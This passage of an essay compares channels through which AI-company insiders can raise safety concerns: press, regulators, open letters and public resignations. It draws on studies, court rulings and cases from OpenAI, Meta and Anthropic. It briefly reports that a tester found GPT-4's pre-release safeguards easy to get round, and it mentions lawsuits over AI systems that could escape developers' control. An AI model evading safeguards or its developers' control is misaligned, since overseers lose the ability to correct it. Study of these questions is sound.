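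If the tester's story appeared two weeks before the launch and everyone moved about as fast as they did with Meta in August 2025, a senator would write to the company the day after the story appeared. The company would announce temporary measures the day after the launch, and the FTC would send its orders two weeks after the launch. The best chance of changing the launch may therefore come when the reporter asks the company for comment, because managers can still fix the problem then and the article can report that they did.

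### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees had discussed in June 2025 whether to alert Canadian police to a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. Management decided against contacting the police and blocked the account, according to The Decoder. A spokesperson said the messages had not met the company's threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. Months later the user became the prime suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

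By 26 February OpenAI said that it had changed its rules and would have referred the messages to the police under the new ones. It promised further steps to satisfy the Canadian government, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). The AI Incident Database lists later events, including a family's lawsuit and a review of OpenAI's protocols by Canada's safety institute. Fortune (2026) reported that in April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town's residents in a letter that a local newspaper published.

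The article gave ministers a specific decision to ask about, which is more useful to them than a general worry about chatbots. Its effect is harder to judge, because a mass shooting would have brought scrutiny anyway and OpenAI said some of the new rules were already in place.

The case also shows when the press is the wrong recipient. An employee who disagreed with management in June 2025 would have achieved little by calling a reporter, who could not have visited the user or assessed the threat. An article would also have exposed the private conversations of somebody who might never have hurt anyone. The police could have acted on the information without making it public. After the shooting, however, the public had a much stronger claim to know how OpenAI handles such warnings in general.

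### Two studies of publicity and misconduct

Individual cases can't show whether publicity usually improves companies' conduct, because journalists choose the stories that look most likely to provoke a public reaction. Two studies of more ordinary misconduct avoid this problem.

Matthew Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator. In 2009 OSHA began issuing a release whenever it fined a workplace at least $40,000 for safety violations. It sent the releases to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*. A factory fined just above the cutoff probably resembles one fined just below it, so which of them gets the publicity is almost a matter of chance. Johnson used this near-random difference to isolate the effect of a release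 on other workplaces.

After an OSHA press release, other workplaces complied much better and had fewer injuries. Talking Biz News put the improvement in compliance at 73%. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. His evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid a costly reaction from their workers. The American Economic Association cautions that the effect may shrink as unions and local newspapers decline.

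In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter (2022) compared violations at local facilities of listed companies before and after a local newspaper closed. They used a database of penalties that Good Jobs First, a watchdog group, compiles from official records. Within three years of a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. The researchers concluded that local economic conditions, local levels of fraud and the state of the companies did not explain the rise.

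Penalties grew much faster than the number of violations. This fits Heese's finding, reported by Talking Biz News, that many violations were more severe in towns without a newspaper. He argued that a company can pay a fine without damage to its reputation if the local media don't draw attention to it. The database contains only misconduct that officials caught, so the true increase could be larger if newspapers also used to help officials find it. But journalists interviewed for *When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On* thought that national newspapers, financial analysts and rating agencies could partly replace a lost local paper.

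Both studies measure violations of existing rules. An inspector had established the facts before OSHA wrote a press release, and nobody needed to argue about whether a missing guard rail was dangerous. When a journalist reports an unclear test result, experts may disagree in the same article about whether it matters, and readers may reasonably dismiss it. Neither study can show how companies respond to that kind of story. Their methods also could not detect a catastrophe that publicity prevented, because no official would have recorded a violation.

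Johnson's explanation could still apply to AI developers, perhaps strongly. They compete for a small number of skilled researchers, many of whom care about safety and could find another job quickly. An article about a cancelled test might make managers worry more about their staff's reaction than their customers'. But his result concerns many workplaces near the one in the news, and there are only a few leading AI developers. The others might finish their own tests to avoid similar coverage, or they might see the first company launch anyway and conclude that skipping tests has few consequences.

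All this favours stories that readers can judge for themselves. Anybody could understand Meta's rules about children without knowing how a chatbot works. Readers would need an expert to interpret the tester's half-finished results, but they would need almost no explanation to understand that a company had promised a test and secretly cancelled it.

### What the insider risks by talking to a reporter

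Boeing dismissed the two auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, in autumn 2007 for releasing company information. They had checked the controls behind the company's financial reports, and from February that year they complained to managers about pressure to rate those controls as effective. Neumann spoke to James at his home in May. Tides forwarded work emails to her from his Boeing computer in July, after a performance review he thought unfair. Boeing suspected a leak before the article appeared on 17 July. It monitored both men's computers and email accounts.

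Tides and Neumann sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report suspected shareholder fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. The act also covers employees who cause information to reach one of those recipients. Tides and Neumann argued that a newspaper article may eventually do that.

The federal appeals court for the western states, including California, rejected the argument in May 2011. Judge Barry Silverman wrote that it would protect a disclosure to practically anyone. He reasoned that Congress could have listed the media or protected "any disclosure", as it did for federal employees, whom courts have protected when they talked to the press. Instead, Congress protected reports to people with the authority or capacity to act on them. The judges left open whether a different clause of the act, on helping with legal proceedings, might sometimes cover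 disclosures to the press. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October, according to Arnold's *SOX Whistleblower Protections Do Not Extend to Employees Disclosing Information*.

The ruling interprets one statute, but California's SB 53 and Grassley's proposed bill also list who can receive a protected report, and neither list includes journalists. An insider in California who goes to a newspaper should therefore assume that SB 53 doesn't protect her, even if it would have protected the same report to the Attorney General. A European insider could cite *Guja*, in which the European Court of Human Rights protected a man who had gone to the press.

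A tester who talks to the press may be lawfully dismissed even if she has also made a protected report. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employer can defend a dismissal by proving that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for another reason. If the tester writes to the SEC on Monday and talks to a newspaper on Friday, the company can say that it dismissed her for breaking its media policy, and her case would then depend on a court disbelieving the company.

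A reporter's promise of confidentiality doesn't stop an employer from identifying the source in other ways. Boeing found the two auditors without James naming them. The tester's company could also search its own systems for whoever copied the message, so she should keep all contact with the reporter off company devices. She can also ask him to find a second source and to avoid quoting any wording that only a few people received.

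Silverman's explanation of the law makes sense when someone has the authority to act. A company shouldn't have to tolerate employees who give its secrets to newspapers when a competent regulator is ready to listen. The explanation is less convincing for AI, because an insider may have a serious concern that no official has clear authority to resolve. In that case, the law protects her for telling officials who can't help, but not for telling the press, whose readers might.

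### Publication can't be undone

A press article reaches customers and voters, but also the company's rivals and anybody looking for a model with weak safeguards, whereas a confidential report reaches a few officials. If the article turns out to be wrong or too detailed, the newspaper can correct it, but people will already have read it. The proportionality requirement is therefore harder to meet when disclosing to the press than to a regulator, even if the documents are the same.

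Even a careful article about the tester's company would tell a would-be poisoner that nobody has finished checking whether its new model can help him. Before the launch, he can't use the model, and the company has a chance to add safeguards or finish the test. If the article came out the day after the launch, he could act on it immediately. The risk of misuse is therefore a reason to publish well before the launch, or to wait until the company has had time to fix the problem.

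Defenders of the press can reply that a journalist can verify a document without printing it. Reuters confirmed that Meta's rulebook was genuine and published selected passages. The tester could similarly let a reporter read her logs on a screen, and the reporter could write only that the early results were unclear. Rivals would learn little about how the company tests its models, and nobody would get instructions.

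This answers much of the objection, but verification has its own risks. Few reporters could interpret the logs, so he might want to show them to a biologist, and his editor and the newspaper's lawyer might ask to see them too. Each extra reader or copy makes a leak more likely. The tester can ask him to agree to conditions before she shows him anything, but she would find it hard to enforce them.

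Withholding a document also has a drawback, because readers have to trust the journalist's selection from it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found the confidentiality of Meta's rulebook understandable but frustrating, since such documents are among the best descriptions of how these systems can be expected to behave. Parents and researchers could have learned more from a fuller version of the rulebook, but they would gain nothing comparable from a record of a model's answers to questions about pathogens.

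The reporter does not need the logs unless the company replies that the missing runs were unnecessary, in which case he may ask for them to check this claim. The tester could instead suggest that he ask an independent biosecurity expert what such a test normally has to cover. He could then challenge the company's answer without seeing the dangerous material.

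## Speaking directly to the public

An insider can reach the public without a journalist by signing an open letter, writing an opinion article or posting a statement when she resigns. She chooses the wording and timing, and she can publish the same evening. But nobody vouches for her. If the tester posts a screenshot of the message cancelling the biological runs, readers can't tell whether it is genuine, and the company can decline to comment. People would have little reason to believe her if she posted anonymously, but signing the post would tell her employer who leaked.

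### Facts and judgements

Most public warnings from AI employees consist largely of professional judgement. The tester could write that her company is reckless, for example, without revealing any confidential information. Writing that it cancelled a test it had promised to finish would reveal a fact that outsiders don't know.

A confidentiality agreement will probably cover the cancelled test but won't normally cover her opinion of the company. A non-disparagement clause, which is a promise not to criticise the employer, might cover that opinion. She could lose her job over either statement. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers, and SB 53 gives a public post no more protection than a call to a newspaper.

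Readers also have to assess facts and judgements differently. Once somebody has confirmed that a test was cancelled, it no longer matters much who revealed it. The value of a judgement depends on the expertise and independence of the person making it, so critics have good reason to examine that person.

### The Right to Warn letter

In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. On 4 June, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name.

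They didn't reveal a particular danger at either company. They argued that developers know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, yet have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell civil society. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested financial benefits.
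2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with those recipients or the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

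In the fourth principle, the signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should try it first. Until then, they argued, employees should remain free to go public.

Companies moved furthest on the first principle. OpenAI had started releasing former employees from the agreements in May, so that change was probably due more to the press coverage than to the letter. In October 2024 OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic committed in its safety policy not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. California's SB 53 later made part of the second principle law by requiring an anonymous channel, but only one inside the company. No leading developer appears to have accepted the fourth principle, the one that would most clearly protect the tester if she posted the message.

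Two years later a much larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It had 1,171 signatories at one count in July, and more than 1,300 according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Junior staff risk little by signing something their own bosses have signed. Like the employees who wrote in support of SB 1047, the signatories revealed no secrets, so the letter hardly counts as a disclosure. It did show, as a single resignation can't, that the worry extended well beyond a few people who had quit. But a request that more than a thousand people will sign has to be fairly general, and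 this one didn't commit any company to slowing down.

### Three resignations in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, posted his resignation letter on X in February 2026. It got more than a million views, according to The American Bazaar. He warned that the world was "in peril" from several interconnected crises, and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. CNN (2026) found his references to Anthropic vague, and the company pointed out that he was not its head of safety. He was also proud of his work there, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. Nothing in the reported passages identifies a decision that anyone could investigate or a change that Anthropic could make, though he may not have been seeking either.

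Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week and explained why in a guest essay for the *New York Times*, which DT Next republished. OpenAI had just begun testing adverts in ChatGPT. Hitzig didn't object to adverts as such. Her worry was that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and that the company would come under growing financial pressure to override its own rules on using such material. She made three proposals:

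- Businesses that use AI to replace skilled labour could pay a surcharge to subsidise free or cheap access for everyone else.
- A board that included independent experts and users' representatives could have binding authority over which conversations advertisers may exploit.
- A trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users could control their data.

She disclosed very little that was new, and she relied on earlier reporting when she suggested that OpenAI already tried to maximise its daily users. But readers could follow her argument from public facts, without trusting her about anything hidden. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* contrasts her concrete warning with Sharma's, but expresses doubt that anyone was hearing it. Nobody seems to have traced a change in OpenAI's advertising to the essay.

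Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September reached far more people. He had spent three years training models, most of it at OpenAI. In seven posts on X, reproduced in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, and he urged researchers at the companies to call for different conditions. By 13 September his first post had 169 million views. According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Jan Leike's posts on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had reached about 6 million.

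Leike had also warned that safety was losing out, so the message alone doesn't explain the difference. Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. A similar number had appeared in a 2022 survey, cited by Nolan, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance of human extinction, or something similarly severe, from losing control of advanced AI. But Hubinger gave his estimate under his own name while still working at Anthropic. Lambert (2026) adds in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that recent events, including the attack on Hugging Face, had made the public more receptive.

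Coxon also arranged an exclusive with the *Wall Street Journal*, which paddo says appeared 18 minutes before his posts. The tester could do the same by letting a newspaper check her documents and publish first, then explaining her reasons in her own words.

Hubinger and the other colleagues who supported Coxon confirmed that people inside these companies are afraid, but they couldn't confirm that the fears are accurate. Lambert thinks that working at the leading developers, especially Anthropic, distorts people's view of technical progress, although he concedes that many of these employees have forecast it better than he did. Critics also attacked Coxon personally, noting that he had joined Anthropic only in July and had worked on training models, not on safety. Those objections are fair when someone is offering a judgement, but they would be a poor answer to a document showing a cancelled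 test.

Coxon's impact is much harder to judge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but he had ruled out halting training in an essay published the day before. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, though paddo says Sanders was already drafting it. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the posts with uniting senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune behind a bill to let regulators block catastrophically risky models. Senate talks on such a power have since stalled.

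That September, OpenAI did say it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. But Florida had already asked a judge to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The summer's hacks and the July letter had also put pressure on the company. Coxon may have added to that pressure, but there is no way to tell how much.

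### From public worry to company conduct

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of a warning because researchers decide at random who reads it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three such experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without reducing their concern about immediate harms such as bias, which worried participants much more throughout.

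So a warning can change what people worry about, at least somewhat. The experiments used headlines rather than testimony from named employees, so they don't show whether an insider's word counts for more. They also measured concern, which is several steps away from a company's actions. Legislators and chief executives take notice only when enough people are worried enough to vote or shop differently.

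Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, but Congress still hasn't given anyone the power to block an unsafe model. With support already this high, persuading a few more people will probably matter less than getting those who agree to treat regulation as a priority.

Some readers have more direct influence than voters do. Coxon addressed his last post to researchers at the companies, and managers have reason to fear how those researchers react. The tester's colleagues may not know that management cancelled the runs. A public post would tell them, and they could then press for the test inside the company.

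### Public warnings as evidence in court

A public statement can also prove useful long after it is made. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking a court order to stop further development of the most advanced models. They rely mainly on California's law against unfair business practices, and also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, among them letting AI systems improve themselves and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

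The nonprofits rely heavily on statements by the companies' leaders. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, cites Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and Elon Musk's 2023 remark that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". A company will struggle to dismiss a danger as fanciful if its own chief executive has estimated its probability. Courts also generally let plaintiffs use a company's statements against it, including those of people authorised to speak for it.

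A former employee doesn't speak for the company, so lawyers would usually have to call her as a witness instead of just quoting her post. But they could use the post to work out whom to call and which records to demand. Here too, a fact such as a broken promise about testing is more useful than a prediction that AI may end badly, because the judge has to find an unlawful practice and the broken promise might be one.

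No court has yet accepted the nonprofits' theory. They must also show that the companies' conduct harmed them, and they say they had to divert resources from other work. The suit could also leave the public less informed. If executives see their candid remarks quoted in a complaint, their lawyers will tell them to be more guarded. Slowing down carries legal risks too. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate suit alleging that four developers illegally agreed to slow AI development, which is close to the pacing agreement Coxon hoped for.

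### Is the public entitled to a warning it can't use?

The democratic argument for going public is that people who bear a serious risk should have some say in whether to take it, which requires knowing about it. People can't opt out of living with a particular AI model the way a patient can refuse an operation after hearing the risks, so voting and public debate are the nearest substitutes. In a licensed industry, officials at least examine the evidence on everyone's behalf. The Right to Warn letter argued that without effective oversight of that kind, employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies accountable to the public.

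The objection is that a general audience can't act on a technical warning. A household that gets a notice about contaminated tap water can boil the water, but there is no equivalent step for a model that might help somebody make a pathogen. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complains that Coxon never says what people are supposed to do. Warnings like that may only frighten people, who may stop listening after hearing enough of them.

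I think this underrates what people can do together. No single reader can protect herself from an engineered outbreak, but voters can demand a testing law and business customers can refuse to buy. Swenson notes that Democrats, who won back control of Congress in November 2026, have been stressing the need to regulate AI, so voters can write to them. This is unlikely to work within eight weeks, but it could affect the next model.

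The objection is more convincing against general warnings. Amodei and Musk have already told the public that AI could be catastrophic, so an employee who repeats the warning gives people little they can use. Customers and legislators can, however, act on the news of the cancelled test. The democratic argument therefore gives the tester a better reason to disclose the cancellation than to share her opinion of the industry.

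The argument doesn't require her to post anything herself, because a newspaper article would inform the same people and somebody would check it before publication. Posting makes more sense if no journalist will publish before the launch, or if an article has already appeared and the company is misrepresenting what she found.

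## Which channel achieves more: the comparative evidence

No published study seems to have compared similar disclosures made to officials, legislators and journalists, so nobody can say whether testimony and official reports generally accomplish more than press exposure. People who go outside their organisation do seem to change more than people who complain only inside it, but they suffer more for it. In two cases where insiders took the same complaint through several channels, press coverage came before the first concession, which was easy for the company to make. Officials took years to get results that demanded more of the company, and sometimes never got them.

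### Going outside compared with staying inside

Terry Dworkin and Melissa Baucus (1998) compared internal and external whistleblowers in 33 cases where an employer had wrongfully fired somebody for reporting wrongdoing. The external whistleblowers had spent less time at the organisation and had stronger evidence. They were more effective in changing how the organisation operated, but they suffered more extensive retaliation.

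Stronger evidence may explain much of the success of those who reported outside the organisation, since a convincing document helps with any recipient. The sample also makes internal reporting look worse than it is, because it includes only employees who were fired and so leaves out those whose managers listened and fixed the problem. And the comparison puts all outside recipients into one group, so it can't show whether an agency did better than a newspaper.

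Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, traced 30 whistleblowers from their first report to their last. They drew the cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, and the cases covered 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Half of the whistleblowers first reported outside their organization, and at least 83% eventually did. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation (a range because the records were incomplete). Whistleblowing harmed the careers of about half and helped those of at least 17%.

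The shift outwards suggests that many internal complaints failed. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only people who eventually succeeded, so the shift doesn't show which outsiders were worth telling.

### Who brings fraud to light

The closest thing to a comparison of officials with the press is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), which identifies who exposed each reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In their 2007 working paper, they credited employees with exposing 19% of the frauds, industry-specific regulators with 16%, the media with 14%, auditors with 14% and the SEC with 6%.

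These figures show who detected frauds, not what happened afterwards. A fraud exposed by a reporter could have gone unpunished or been punished later by an agency. Crediting each fraud to a single discoverer also leaves out cooperation, such as an employee tipping off a journalist. And the SEC's low share is weak evidence of what a tip to it can achieve today, because its current whistleblower reward programme began only after the period studied.

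Two other results are more useful to an AI insider. Industry regulators exposed far more frauds than the SEC did, which may mean that officials who know a trade notice things that general investigators miss. For AI, the EU AI Office comes closest to a regulator of that kind, and the United States has no equivalent. The second result is a change after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts. People whose job was to detect fraud found 35% of the cases before the act and slightly more than half afterwards. The scandals that led to the act may explain part of the rise, because they made everybody more alert. But the rise still suggests that the ranking of channels can change when the law does, so a study of AI disclosures made before August 2026, when the AI Office got its powers, might already be a poor guide.

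Dyck and colleagues also found that the chance to build a reputation was a weak incentive for exposing fraud, except for journalists working on large cases. An insider will therefore probably find it easier to interest a reporter in a danger at a famous developer than in the same danger at an obscure one.

### What each channel costs the insider

In 1999 Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe published a much larger study of retaliation. India Environment Portal's interview about the research, *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*, describes a sample of 394 whistleblowers and 218 "silent observers", who had seen wrongdoing and told nobody. Employers fired or forced out 69% of those who had reported internally and about 84% of those who had reported externally.

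Rothschild and Miethe found that retaliation was worst when the misconduct was part of how the organisation made its money. If people with the most damaging information are also the most likely to report outside the organisation, some of the 15-point gap reflects what they revealed rather than whom they told. Retaliation rates also depend heavily on how researchers find their subjects. Beri and Baker counted unjust dismissals in only 20% to 30% of their cases, although their narrower measure left out forced resignations.

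*Vast Majority of Corporate Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Stem from Internal Disclosures* (2024), by the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, seems to point the other way. It summarises a working paper by Stephen Kohn, one of the firm's founders, on retaliation cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank acts. Most of these cases began with a report inside the company, not to the government.

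The two findings are compatible because far more people report internally. Suppose 900 employees complain to a manager and 20% of them suffer retaliation, while 100 go to an agency and 30% of them suffer it. Internal reports then account for 180 of the 210 cases, or 86%, even though going to an agency is riskier per person. Kohn's result therefore shows that complaining internally isn't safe, but not that the tester would be safer with an agency than with her manager, to whom she has already complained twice.

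None of these researchers separated the risk of talking to a journalist from the risk of talking to an official. An article does give the company more evidence for tracing the source. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of AI disclosures made through the press, includes a report that OpenAI's security team built a custom version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents. The team fed it news articles, and it identified who had had access to the leaked information. A confidential report to an agency gives the company no text to compare with its files, at least until officials start asking questions.

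### Why the known cases mislead

The press may look very effective in lists of famous whistleblowers mostly because those lists leave out successes that stayed confidential. Suppose 100 insiders go to a regulator and 100 go to journalists. The regulator gets 30 problems fixed but works confidentially, so the public hears about only five of them. The journalists get 20 problems fixed, and the public can read about all of them. A count of known successes would give the press 20 and the regulator five, even though the regulator got more problems fixed.

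These numbers are invented, and the bias can also run the other way. Nobody keeps a record of the insiders whom reporters never called back, so the press's failures are as hard to count as the regulator's successes. The comparison is harder still because editors prefer stories about serious, well-documented problems, and companies respond to such problems whoever raises them.

AIWI's staff reviewed more than 70 AI whistleblowing cases and published 22, six with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous ones. AIWI reports that the company made some change afterwards in all six named cases. The success rate is 100% mostly because people remember whistleblowers who succeeded. The changes also vary in size. Shane Jones, a Microsoft employee, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate that the company's image generator produced violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft updated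 some safety features but kept the product on the market.

The press looks less effective in the 16 anonymous cases, dating from March 2025 to February 2026, because they were listed for having been published, whether or not anything came of it. According to AIWI, officials or legislators responded in some way to seven of them, but only one, the Meta chatbot rulebook, led a company to change a safety policy. Some of the official responses may not have resulted from the coverage. French police raided xAI's offices days after the *Washington Post* reported former employees' accounts of the company's Grok chatbot, but they were probably already preparing the raid, since police rarely plan one that quickly.

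No matching list exists for reports to officials. The SEC comes closest, since it publishes totals. According to Beri and Baker, it paid awards to 47 people in a year when it received nearly 25,000 tips. These figures don't give a success rate either, because the awards were for tips from earlier years and went only to people whose information led to large penalties.

Researchers can get around part of the problem with access to confidential records. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied internal reports using data from a company that runs hotlines for other firms. Firms whose employees used the hotline more went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay smaller settlements. A similar study of AI would need intake records from the AI Office or California's Attorney General, including the reports that officials rejected, and a way to find insiders whom journalists turned away.

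### What AI insiders know and trust

In 2025 AIWI surveyed employees of the leading AI developers about how they would raise a concern. Its founder, Karl Koch, described the early results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand a report or act on it. More than 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and 55% didn't know about the internal whistleblowing policy that their company claimed to have.

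*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes some of the answers. One employee thought anonymous disclosure to journalists "might be the most effective approach" for urgent and significant concerns, but would have preferred a more direct and structured channel. Another knew of no way to report to the government and believed that doing so would breach a confidentiality agreement. That belief was wrong at least for reports to the SEC, because an SEC rule prohibits obstructing them.

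AIWI recruited people through its own network and an open call, so the respondents were probably more worried about these questions than their colleagues were. They also answered before the AI Office opened its whistleblower tool and before California's SB 53 took effect. AIWI has since started another survey, with Coventry University, that covers disclosure channels and could show whether insiders have noticed the new options.

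The answers measure trust in officials rather than how well they perform, but trust affects performance. If the best-informed employees expect nothing from an agency, they take their evidence elsewhere, and the agency never gets the chance to prove them wrong. Companies could help by explaining the options to their staff, though some companies don't want to. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign about internal whistleblowing channels.

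The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, faced this choice himself in late 2022, when he was an external tester of GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. The testers were given a version that was supposed to refuse harmful requests, but he found its safeguards trivially easy to get round. OpenAI's staff wouldn't tell him whether anyone was worried. He thought no regulator would understand the problem, and he feared that a press story would only attract more money and speed the technology up. A friend suggested OpenAI's board. The board member he spoke to was confident of getting access to GPT-4, which implied that the board had not been using it. OpenAI then dropped him from the testing programme for discussing his concerns with outsiders.

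Labenz chose the board largely by ruling out everyone else. His worry about the press is specific to the AI industry. When a newspaper exposes a dangerous drug, rival companies don't usually rush to make it, but a report that a model is alarmingly capable can encourage rivals to build one like it. None of the comparative studies measures this harm.

### OpenAI's exit agreements, channel by channel

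In 2024 several groups took the same grievance, OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements for departing employees, to the press, the SEC and the Senate, so the results can be compared. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign one, which put at risk about $2 million in equity, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI. He said so on the forum LessWrong before the story became widely known.

| Date (2024) | Channel | Disclosure or demand | What followed |
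|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May | Press | Vox reported the terms of the agreements | The next day Sam Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would |
| 22 May | Press | Vox published internal documents with senior executives' signatures | Within two days OpenAI was telling former employees that it had released them from the promise |
| 1 July | SEC | Insiders wrote to the SEC's chair, asking for an investigation of OpenAI's agreements | No public action; Wilson and colleagues described the complaint as unresolved in June 2025 |
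| 22 July | Legislators | Five senators asked Altman about safety and about the agreements | By 1 August Altman had repeated that the terms were void and said that OpenAI was arranging to give the US safety institute early access to its next model |
| 1 August | Legislators | Senator Chuck Grassley asked for proof that staff were free to talk to the authorities | In October OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns |

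The press clearly got the fastest result. OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) recount in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. This happened before anybody had written to the SEC's chair, so the officials and senators, who were not yet involved, could not have caused it.

But the comparison isn't quite fair to the senators, because whoever goes first gets the easiest concession. If they had written in April, OpenAI might have given in just as fast. The law may also have helped the reporters. OpenAI's lawyers presumably knew that the SEC had fined other companies over agreements that discouraged reports to it, so they had a legal reason to drop the terms, apart from any embarrassment.

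The insiders who went to the SEC complained about the ban on criticism, but they also alleged that OpenAI made employees give up the rewards Congress had created for whistleblowers and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Former employees who wanted to criticise OpenAI in public got most of what they needed in a week, while current employees who wanted to talk to the government were still waiting for a full answer a year later. OpenAI had said it did not prohibit disclosures to law enforcement, but Wilson and colleagues noted that the statement didn't clearly rule out punishing employees who made them, and didn't seem to cover disclosures to Congress.

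The senators received answers, but it is hard to tell whether their letter led to any changes. Altman described the arrangement with the safety institute as work already in progress. The letter may have sped it up or only given him an occasion to announce it.

Nobody outside OpenAI could easily check the release either. According to a LessWrong post cited by AIWI, the agreements bound more than 500 people, and only five were publicly confirmed as released. The others may well have received the company's message without announcing it. A journalist had to rely on whoever replied, while an agency with the power to demand records could have established who had been released.

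### Why a contract is an easy target

OpenAI could end the problem by sending some emails. By its own account, it had never used its power to cancel anyone's equity, so it lost almost nothing by giving that power up. The change delayed no product and helped no rival. Anyone who could read a contract could also understand the evidence, so experts had no technical question to argue about. The terms harmed the company's own staff, whom competitors were eager to hire.

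A dangerous development programme differs on nearly every point. Slowing it down is expensive, and managers can sincerely believe the programme is safe enough when experts disagree about the danger. They would also have to keep their word at every later release, whereas cancelling a contract is generally permanent.

Another disclosure about OpenAI through the same channel less than a year later shows the difference. In April 2025 eight people familiar with its testing told the *Financial Times* that the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. They said that testers had previously found some dangerous capabilities only two months into a six-month evaluation, and that staff had tested earlier versions of models than the ones the company released. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

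AIWI lists three consequences: the evaluation organisation METR corroborated the account, the article influenced the debate about OpenAI's safety framework, and members of Congress began asking questions. It doesn't record that OpenAI gave its testers more time. So OpenAI gave way within a week when journalists exposed a contract, but apparently did not when they exposed rushed testing. Two cases prove little, and the evidence also differed, since Vox had documents while the *Financial Times* relied on what people told it. Still, what OpenAI had to give up in each case seems to explain the difference better than the choice of channel does.

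The tester's case falls between the two. Like the former employees, she has documents that anyone can understand. But what she wants would delay a launch, so she shouldn't rely on the exit agreements case to predict how her company will react.

### Frances Haugen and Facebook

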